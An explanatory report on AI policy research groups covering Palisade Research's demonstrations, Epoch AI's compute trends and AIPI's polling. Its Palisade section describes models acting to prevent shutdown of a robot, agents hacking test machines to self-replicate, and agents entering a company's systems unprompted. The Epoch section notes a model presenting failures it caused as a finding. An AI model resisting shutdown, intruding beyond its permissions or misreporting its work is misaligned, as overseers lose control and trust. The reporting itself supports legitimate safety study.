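Ladish had advised the White House and the Department of Defense, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey Ladish* (2025), but for a long time Palisade's staff visited Washington only occasionally. In 2025 Dave Kasten joined to lead a full-time presence there. Palisade says it briefed dozens of policymakers that year, including members of Congress and executive branch officials, and found that they valued explanations of other groups' work as well as its own. Its staff have shown officials METR's time-horizon chart and the written reasoning of models that Apollo tested.

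Palisade also hired Petr Lebedev, formerly a lead writer and director at the science channel Veritasium, to make videos for the public. Its staff advise Tristan Harris before media appearances, and they arranged test audiences for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress.

### The 2026 demonstrations

In February 2026 Palisade extended its shutdown experiment to a physical robot. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model steering a robot dog on patrol around a room. When the model saw a person press a red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Telling it to allow shutdown reduced the behavior in simulated trials but did not end it. A robot makes the problem easier to picture, but the model still had a task that shutdown would interrupt, so the experiment does not help resolve the dispute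 over motives.

Palisade's next study, in May, tested the ability of AI agents to self-replicate. Palisade chose this ability partly because officials found the risk concrete and showed interest in it. Its researchers told the agents to break into another computer on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there, which could then attack the next machine. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year. Palisade was now testing successive generations of models on the same problem, as Ladish had proposed in 2024, and the result was closer to a measurement than those of its earlier studies.

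Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that autonomous self-replication is "no longer hypothetical". But the two highest-profile models, Claude and GPT-5.4, installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, rather than themselves. Only the Qwen agents reproduced their own weights, and they succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts, depending on the version. The experiment also covered only part of what METR meant by autonomous replication in 2023, since the agents did not have to earn money or rent computers.

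Outside experts questioned how hard the targets were. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting on its own. The Hugging Face breach two months later weakened the objection that the targets were too easy, because OpenAI's agents got into a real company's production systems without anyone telling them to. The breach did not show that agents could also copy a frontier model's weights out of its developer's computers, and Palisade's experiment did not attempt this.

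### Demonstrator and advocate

Palisade is open about wanting a particular outcome. In a 2024 job advertisement, *LLM Red Teaming Researcher*, it described itself as raising policymakers' awareness and "aiming to slow potentially dangerous research". For 2026, it planned to help policymakers draft proposals to have ready when they needed to act.

Palisade's advocacy does not make its results false. Outsiders have reproduced the shutdown behavior with Palisade's code, and Palisade has published results that weakened its case, such as the finding that the newer OpenAI models did not cheat at chess. Advocacy is more likely to influence which scenarios Palisade builds and how it describes them. An organization that wants to slow AI research has little reason to spend months on a scenario in which models behave well, and even careful records of its experiments will not include the ones it never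 considered.

Palisade supplies measurements as well as demonstrations. It has entered AI agents in hacking competitions, which rank them against people, and GPT-5 finished ahead of 93% of the human competitors in one elite event. It also planned to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically to find out when worrying behavior appears, which would answer some of its critics.

Palisade is therefore no longer a single-service organization. It is still known for its demonstrations, but it also does measurement work, trains public advocates and helps write policy. In Washington, where its staff explain METR's and Apollo's findings as well as their own, its work resembles that of a generalist strategy group that has its own laboratory.

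## Trend data: Epoch AI

While METR, Apollo and Palisade study how particular models behave, Epoch AI began by measuring what goes into models across the whole field and over decades. Its database has grown from 123 systems in 2022 to more than 3,700. For each system, staff try to record the training compute, training data, hardware, cost and number of parameters. Policymakers usually see the results as a single growth rate, such as fivefold a year. That rate depends on which models Epoch AI counts and on its estimates for the many models whose developers publish no figure.

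### Choosing the models

Any trained model with reliable documentation can be included in the database, but Epoch AI bases many of its trends on a smaller group of models it calls notable. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognized task, or comparable historical importance. A model also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million and more than 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far. Staff can add others at their discretion. Epoch AI lists 1,128 of 3,731 models as meeting at least one criterion.

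These rules affect the trend. The cost rule admits models because they are expensive, so it favors large ones. The citation requirement was only 1,000 when Epoch AI updated its trends in 2024. Coverage is also uneven. Just 215 models date from before 2010, and most of those are ones that textbooks and reviews mention. Staff add famous releases within days but may take months to add lesser-known ones, so famous models are overrepresented in the most recent part of any chart.

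Epoch AI uses a simpler rule for the largest models. It counts a model as part of the frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Epoch AI then doesn't have to judge the model's importance, but it still has to know that the model exists and roughly how much compute was used to train it.

### Estimating training compute

Some developers publish their training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. Staff prefer to count the operations, which for most language models takes one line:

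training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more, for a total of about six. If the model reads its data several times, each pass counts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Epoch AI counts only the active ones.

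OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The second method estimates training compute from the hardware used and how long it ran. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time, spread over many chips. A V100 can perform at most 125 trillion operations a second, but chips in large training runs typically achieve only 30% to 50% of their maximum because they sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish. Assuming 30%, Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds, by 125 trillion and by 0.3, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

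When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of other models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find how much compute the model probably needed. This method assumes that compute and scores are correlated, so Epoch AI warns researchers not to use the estimates as evidence of that correlation.

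Each entry has a confidence grade that stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of three either way, "likely" within a factor of ten, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch AI grades its estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The interval therefore runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes two thresholds that lawmakers have used, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

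### From estimates to a growth rate

Errors of this size matter less for the long-run trend, because compute has grown several hundred million-fold since 2010. To find the trend, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of each model's compute, as METR does with time horizons:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is the publication date in years, and compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. A slope of b = 0.6 means compute grows fourfold a year, or doubles every six months. Random errors in the estimates for single models mostly cancel out, but an error that grows over time, such as increasingly underestimating the newest models, would bias the slope.

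Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, fitted such lines to 121 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. After 2010, when deep learning took off, compute doubled every 5.7 months among systems of ordinary size. The third era began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. In this era, 16 very large systems formed a separate line far above the rest, doubling every 9.9 months.

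Earlier estimates of the doubling time differed widely. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI had found 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, using 15 systems, and Alex Lyzhov had found more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues thought the estimates differed because both analyses had fitted one line to two trends. But they had picked out the very large systems, which formed one of the trends, by intuition and found a statistical rule for the choice afterward. They wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

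In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with three times as many compute estimates. It found that compute for notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Compute for frontier models had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018 if two unusually large versions of AlphaGo were excluded, and 3.3 if they were included. Epoch AI recommended summarizing the growth as four to five times a year. It now estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

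The 9.9-month doubling time from 2022 amounts to growth of only 2.3 times a year. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, the different rates predict very different dates for the largest model to cross each legal threshold:

| Growth per year | Largest model passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Largest model passes 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (very large systems, 2022 analysis) | July 2024 | Spring 2027 |
| 4 times | November 2022 | July 2024 |
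| 5 times | July 2022 | December 2023 |
| First model in Epoch AI's data | GPT-4, March 2023 | Grok-3, February 2025 |

An official who relied on the slowest rate would have expected the 10²⁶ threshold to matter about two years later than it did. Using the faster rates, the official would have expected it four to 14 months too early. Part of that error arises because developers train record models only occasionally and then exceed a threshold by a wide margin, as GPT-4 did by a factor of two. The fit is better when measured by training compute instead of dates. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies average growth of 4.2 times a year since GPT-3.

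Epoch AI's data already included GPT-4 when it found the growth rate of four to five times a year, so the rate did not predict GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for the frontier, so a forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose from a much wider range.

### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same figure appears in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a "systemic risk", and their developers have had extra duties since August 2025.

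Developers know how much compute they used, so none of these laws relies on Epoch AI's estimates to classify a model. Outside estimates help officials choose the compute threshold and can reveal a developer that has not reported passing it.

When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, very few models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts more than 30 by June 2025, with developers releasing about two a month during 2024. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

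For the 10²⁶ threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) contains three scenarios. Its researchers projected the size of the largest training run each year from spending, chip prices and training time. They then assumed that compute would be spread among other models roughly as it had been since 2010, and adjusted for how many developers would keep up with the leader:

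| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The researchers first assumed more spending in the median and aggressive scenarios, but lowered it because those training runs would have needed an unreasonable amount of electricity. The highest forecast for 2030 is almost nine times the lowest, so the table is a poor guide to how many staff a regulator should hire. It is better evidence that a fixed threshold will come to cover more than a handful of models, since that happens even in the scenario where investment stalls.

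The forecasts also count models somewhat differently from the laws. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but a regulator might treat them as two. Epoch AI also includes only notable models, which matters more for lower thresholds. It knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable.

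The number of heavily regulated companies need not grow with the number of models. California applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which few companies will reach however many models they train. Lawmakers could also set a compute threshold relative to the largest model at the time. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. But as such a threshold rises, older models drop out of regulation even though they are no less capable than before. That makes sense if the main worry is the unknown abilities of the newest models, but much less sense if a certain level of ability is dangerous whenever it appears.

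Epoch AI, which makes no policy recommendations, points out only that regulators must either cope with many more models or raise the threshold.

### From free data to paid advice

Epoch AI gave its data away before it sold anything. The 2022 paper came with a public dataset and an interactive chart. By the time the organization launched that June, Our World in Data, The Economist and the OECD had featured the work. Epoch AI later became a data provider for Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field. Anyone can still download and reuse the data for free.

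Government work came later. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists consultations for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024 and 2025, and a study of successive generations of AI chips for ARIA in 2025. It also lists technical consultations in 2026 for the EU AI Office, which oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Other customers include AI developers, the investment firm Bridgewater and the Electric Power Research Institute, which worked with Epoch AI on a report about the electricity demands of AI training. METR paid Epoch AI for help with a software engineering benchmark.

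These customers mostly buy explanations of how general trends affect their own decisions. Epoch AI wrote short private reports on questions from ARIA and from a charity interested in biological AI models, then published the data it had collected. It tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its clients, and it spends any profit on public research. Grants still provide most of its income.

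The free data probably helped Epoch AI find these customers, because officials could judge the quality of its work before paying for any. It is harder to tell how much the paid advice has influenced policy, because the list doesn't give the subjects of the British or European consultations and Epoch AI accepts that some government work has to stay confidential.

Epoch AI has been more cautious about secrecy in dealing with AI companies. In June 2025 Sevilla wrote that it was considering whether to test unreleased models, as METR and Apollo do, but worried that nondisclosure agreements would keep it from sharing what it learned.

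### What developers keep to themselves

Epoch AI's original method relies on developers to publish details of their models, and many no longer do. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* names Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora as models with too little public information for an estimate. In the data behind the threshold forecasts, only 44 of the 70 notable new models from 2023 had a compute figure.

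Epoch AI searched public leaderboards, including Chinese ones, for undisclosed models above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold. This method works only while high scores require a lot of compute. As training methods improve, smaller models reach those scores too, and the search wrongly flags more models.

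The gap now affects the headline trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. If training compute had kept growing four to five times a year, the largest run would have reached 2.5 to 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, five to seven times Grok 4's total. Either developers have trained such models without revealing their size, or the largest runs have stopped growing at the old rate. The public data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for policy.

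Epoch AI now also uses satellite images and permits to track AI data centers, which are harder to hide than training runs. The largest it knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, cost about $35 billion and has computing power equal to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so by the hardware method, the site could complete about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, nearly five times what Grok 4 used. A training run as large as the old trend predicts is therefore physically possible. The images can't show whether anyone has carried one out, because the same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments.

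Data on chips also suggest that fivefold growth can't last indefinitely. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in the largest training runs to more chips, with longer training and better chips also contributing. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the record for a single data center doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. If training runs grew fivefold a year while total capacity grew 2.5-fold, the largest run would need eight times its present share of the world's AI chips after three years, unless it also lasted longer.

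Epoch AI expected rapid growth to remain possible for the rest of the decade. Its *AI in 2030* (2025) projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time. It listed shortages of chips or energy, a loss of investor confidence and strict regulation among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. Epoch AI also thought that using AI to automate research could speed up growth.

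### Compute and ability

Even a complete record of training compute would be a weaker guide to ability than it once was. In 2024 Epoch AI called compute the best predictor of broad AI capabilities, and estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from greater scale. The remaining third is still a problem for a fixed compute threshold, because as better methods let developers get the same ability from less compute, models below the threshold become as capable as those lawmakers meant to cover.

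Ranking models by training compute can also miss differences in ability. DeepSeek's R1 is much better than its V3 at problems that require long reasoning, but the two rank close together because both depend on the same compute-intensive first stage of training. Many current models also improve their answers by reasoning for longer when someone uses them, which training compute doesn't measure.

Epoch AI has responded by measuring ability more directly. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which it can calculate without knowing how a company trained its model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 in October and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174.

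Epoch AI also makes its own benchmarks. The best known is FrontierMath, for which more than 70 mathematicians wrote hundreds of original problems. It was a project with OpenAI, and it later led to a dispute over who had paid for it and who could see the answers. A newer benchmark tests whether models can win Slay the Spire, a strategy game that requires planning far ahead and clicking accurately. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty.

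The quality of an index depends on the benchmarks it combines, and Epoch AI has begun checking benchmarks made by others. In one batch of eight that autumn, it verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

### Could AI do Epoch AI's work?

Many benchmarks, like METR's original tasks, include only work that a computer can grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt to get closer to real work by giving models tasks from the jobs of Epoch AI's staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and the planning of studies. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

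In the first round, in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Each met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI can do 65% of the work, because a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

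Epoch AI published a second round on 17 November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched the standard of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the Capabilities Index.

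Two models that the index rates as equals differed on these tasks, which is a good reason not to treat one capability score as a forecast of how useful a model will be at work. But a handful of tasks from one small research organization can't show how models would do in other jobs, and with a single attempt at each task, luck could account for part of any difference. The average also understates how much AI already does at Epoch AI, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results. They removed it because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step.

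## Polling: the AI Policy Institute

Epoch AI leaves policy recommendations to others, but the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) set out "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and to persuade lawmakers to regulate AI. AIPI reasoned that politicians have an incentive to slow AI development if most voters want it slowed. That reasoning depends on accurate polls and on voters caring enough about AI to reward or punish politicians over it.

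### The first poll

Press accounts disagree about some of the answers to AIPI's first poll, YouGov's survey of 1,001 voters in July 2023, so it is safer to start from the toplines, the overall percentages for each question. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the group kept updating until January 2024, records them in detail:

| Statement, choice or proposal | Answers |
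|---|---|
| "AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event" | Extremely likely 28%, very likely 25%, somewhat likely 33%, not at all likely 7% |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", or do both more quickly | Slow down 72%, more quickly 12% |
| "We should go slowly and deliberately", or "We should speed up development" | Slowly 82%, speed up 8% |
| "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry" | Agree 82%, disagree 13% |
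| A federal agency regulating the use of AI | Support 56%, oppose 14% |

AIPI's press release said that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, though its subheading said 83%. The topline results match the 86% figure, which includes the third of voters who answered "somewhat likely". Just over half chose one of the two stronger answers. The recorded options did not include "not very likely", so a voter who thought a catastrophe was possible but improbable had no obvious answer to pick.

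The release also said that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov had asked voters how concerned they were about such a threat, and the 76% again includes a third who were "somewhat" concerned. Some of those voters may think the threat will probably never arise.

The release reported that voters favored slowing AI down by 72% to 8%, but that pair of figures matches neither question in the table. AIPI seems to have taken the first number from one question and the second from the other. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) repeated 72% and 8%, while the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gave 82% and 8%. The mistake hardly changes the result, since voters favored going slowly by at least six to one on both questions.

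Some findings fitted AIPI's purpose less well. AIPI had said it would focus on catastrophic outcomes, but of the seven risks YouGov listed, voters worried most about AI being used to hack their personal data. A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research fell short of majority support, with 49% for it and 25% against.

### What the margin of error covers

AIPI stated a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points either way. Pollsters normally calculate this margin for a result of 50%, where it is widest, and at 95% confidence:

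margin = 1.96 × √(d × 0.25 / n)

Here n is the number of respondents and d is the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance of the results. A simple random sample has no weights, so d is 1, and 1,001 people give a margin of 3.1 points. Weighting raises the margin to 3.3 points because the pollster counts people from underrepresented groups more heavily, which makes the result depend more on fewer people. The larger margin implies a design effect of about 1.13, so the poll is as precise as an unweighted random sample of roughly 880.

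Heavier weighting can reduce precision far more than this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults, a third more than AIPI, but its design effect of 1.67 gave it a wider margin of error, 3.48 points. Several of AIPI's later polls were even less precise. AIPI stated a margin of 5.2 points for a July 2024 poll of 1,000 Californians, which is what a random sample of about 355 would give.

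The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down a June 2026 poll by group. Hispanic voters were 55 of the 1,007 respondents, or about 5%, and AIPI weighted them up to 11%. The margin of error for that group alone is at least 13 points, so the poll gives only a very rough estimate of Hispanic voters' views.

The formula also assumes that the pollster drew respondents at random. AIPI's respondents come from web panels, whose members signed up to answer surveys. Weighting by age, race, education and past vote corrects for differences in those traits, but cannot correct for panel members being, say, more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education. Some respondents also click through without reading, so AIPI weights them by whether they pass attention checks.

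Wording and context can matter more than any of this. In 2023, three surveys asked Americans whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same sentence from a public statement by AI researchers and executives. AIPI's poll found that 70% agreed. Rethink Priorities, the think tank that sponsored Epoch AI and Apollo, found 59%, and a poll YouGov published itself found 55%. YouGov carried out both the highest and the lowest, about six weeks apart. Sampling error would explain a gap of four or five points between them, but the gap was 15. AIPI polled only voters, and its respondents may have read different questions beforehand.

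People also tend to agree with survey statements. In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which tracks American attitudes to AI, 71% supported government regulation to slow AI development. That should leave at most 29% opposed, but when the researchers asked instead whether people opposed it, 37% said they did.

Many respondents have probably never thought about the subject. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked voters whether companies should "open source" powerful models, which in practice means publishing their weights. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* explains that the question didn't mention weights because most respondents would not know what they were. After reading brief arguments, voters opposed open sourcing by 47% to 23%. This result shows how they react to those arguments rather than a settled view of a policy that few of them had heard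 of.

### What other pollsters found

Other polls can show which of AIPI's findings survive a change of question. On the pace of AI, the options matter a great deal. AIPI's questions made voters choose between slower and faster or say they were unsure, and Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a similar choice in the Axios Harris poll. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* let people take neither side. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) let them say that the pace was about right. AI Impacts' list adds an early poll by Public First, and AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research group NORC, asked about the pace in October 2026:

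| Survey | Choice | Slower, or too fast | Faster, or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | Slow down, accelerate or keep the same pace | 33% | 11% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | Slow down or go more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| AIMS, 2023 | Too fast, fine or too slow | 49% | 2.5% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow down, speed up or neither | 47% | 24% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slowly and right the first time, or quickly with mistakes | 77% | 23% |
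| Pew, February 2026 | Too quickly, about right or too slowly | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov, May to June 2026 | Too quickly, about right or too slowly | 65% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% | 8% |

In every survey, people who wanted AI to slow down outnumbered those who wanted it to speed up by at least about two to one. AIPI was right about that in 2023. But the surveys with a middle option suggest that people who wanted a slowdown were not yet a majority, and that AIPI's 72% included many who would have chosen the current pace if the question had included it.

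By 2026 a clear majority said AI was moving too fast, even when offered a middle option. Opinion may have hardened, but the earlier and later results come from different pollsters who asked different questions. The Pew Research Center has asked one question the same way since 2021. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the share who are more concerned than excited about AI at 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Most of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%.

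Polls also find distrust of AI companies when the question is worded differently. AIPI asked people whether they agreed that executives "can't be trusted", a wording that invites agreement. Ipsos asked in June 2023 whether people trusted AI developers to act responsibly, and 83% did not. People were less distrustful when asked about a specific promise. In July, 48% told Ipsos they trusted AI companies to keep the voluntary commitments the companies had just made to the White House, and 42% did not.

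Every 2023 poll on AI Impacts' list that asked about a federal agency found support between 50% and 70%, but opposition varied much more. AIPI highlighted a margin of more than three to one, but 30% of its respondents were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Monmouth University, which polled by telephone, found almost the same support as AIPI, at 55%, but 41% were opposed and hardly anyone was undecided. Support for an agency also does not imply confidence in it. In the June Ipsos poll, 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI.

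AIPI found less support for a pause than most other polls did. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favor after giving respondents arguments on both sides, and YouGov found 56% to 58% in several polls. YouGov's first poll had found 69%, but it showed respondents a message in favor of a pause before asking the question.

Findings about extinction depend most on wording. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) notes that the median estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity was 1% in one survey and 15% in another. Its author thought people's real view, if they had one, must be well below 15%, because respondents ranked several other dangers higher. Polls find broad concern about survival more consistently. Our World in Data's November 2026 review of AI polling includes a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human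 survival, close to AIPI's 76% three years earlier.

The same review compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. Pollsters did not always agree on this. In early 2023, Monmouth found that 41% expected AI to do more harm than good and 9% expected more good than harm. Less than three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 49% expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good.

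### Concern and priority

Voters can want AI regulated and still base their vote on other issues, such as food prices. AI Impacts reported that fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue in 2023. In a Fox News poll, AI ranked 13th of 16 issues for concern, although 56% of respondents said they were concerned about it. In a Rethink Priorities survey, 71% said that in daily life they worried about harm from AI only a little or not at all.

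AIPI admitted in its launch release that AI was less salient than other issues, and attributed this to the technology's modest effects so far. This is a serious weakness in its argument about incentives. A politician who ignores 72% of voters on a subject they rarely think about may lose few votes, and may gain a lot from the companies and donors who follow it closely. Polls that measure only preferences can't show whether an issue changes votes. AIPI did look at this a year later in California, when it asked voters whether a legislator's support for an AI bill would affect their choice at the next election.

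### How AIPI finds an audience

AIPI gives lawmakers its polls for free, so it has to attract their attention rather than win contracts. It started by seeking press coverage. It gave its first poll to Axios as an exclusive, and Axios, The Hill and the Washington Examiner all covered it on 9 August 2023. AIPI held back the answers on specific policies for a second release, so that one survey made news twice. In that release, its staff highlighted the 65% of respondents who wanted developers to show that advanced models are safe before releasing them.

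The AI Policy Institute then asked about whatever officials were debating. Its *Poll* on EU-style rules for the United States surveyed 1,222 voters on a single day in December 2023, the month in which EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. A web panel makes this speed possible, which is useful to legislators who have to vote before an academic survey would come out. But voters are judging a proposal they may have first read about a minute earlier, in a description written by a group that has taken a side.

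Other advocates work the same way. While the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the children's media group Common Sense Media published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025).

### The fight over SB 1047

AIPI's biggest test was California's Senate Bill 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to make plans for preventing mass casualties or damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its plan or had an inadequate one, if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

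AIPI first polled Californians about SB 1047 on 9 July 2024. The question described the bill's safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, then gave supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons and opponents' warnings about red tape, companies leaving the state, and harm to small and open-source developers. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reports that 59% supported the bill, 20% opposed it and 22% were unsure. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, promoted the results in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024).

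Support was softer than that figure suggests. Only 47% of the same respondents said their representatives should vote for the bill, and 38% were unsure. If a legislator had supported it, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference.

In early August AIPI polled again, on changes Anthropic proposed to the bill. In its *Poll* on the amendments, 65% supported the bill as written, and 17% agreed with Anthropic that companies should be liable only after a catastrophe. AIPI called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger version. Legislators nevertheless amended the bill to meet many of Anthropic's objections.

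The California Chamber of Commerce then promoted a poll with the opposite result. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, Rosenblatt (2024) found that 28% of likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. According to the question, the bill would create a new state agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The question included opponents' argument about lost jobs and investment but no argument from supporters. The previous question had primed respondents with the claim that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs in five years.

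The American Prospect obtained the wording and pointed out that the $100 million threshold exempted small startups. Wiener called the survey a push poll, meaning one designed to sway people rather than measure their views, and said it "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the question used the bill's language on penalties. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill thought AIPI's question was much fairer, though people could dispute which arguments it included.

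AIPI's wording had critics too. In September it wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. Their question about SB 1047 mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It presented the opponents' case first and gave them a stronger argument, that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source developers. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% in favor and 25% against.

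Two of the bill's co-sponsors also published polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety found 77% support in May, and Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) announced the result of a national survey in September:

| Poll in 2024 | Commissioned or promoted by | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% | Not given |
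| 9 July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| 4 to 5 August | AIPI | 65% | 25% |
| 9 to 12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AIPI | 70% | Not given |
| 13 to 14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 62% | 25% |
| September, nationwide | Economic Security Project Action | 80% | 20% |

The September poll is the best single estimate because Ball, who wanted a different answer, helped write it. Its result is close to AIPI's own July figure, so AIPI's wording probably did not create the majority. The Chamber's poll found a plurality against the bill, probably because of its wording.

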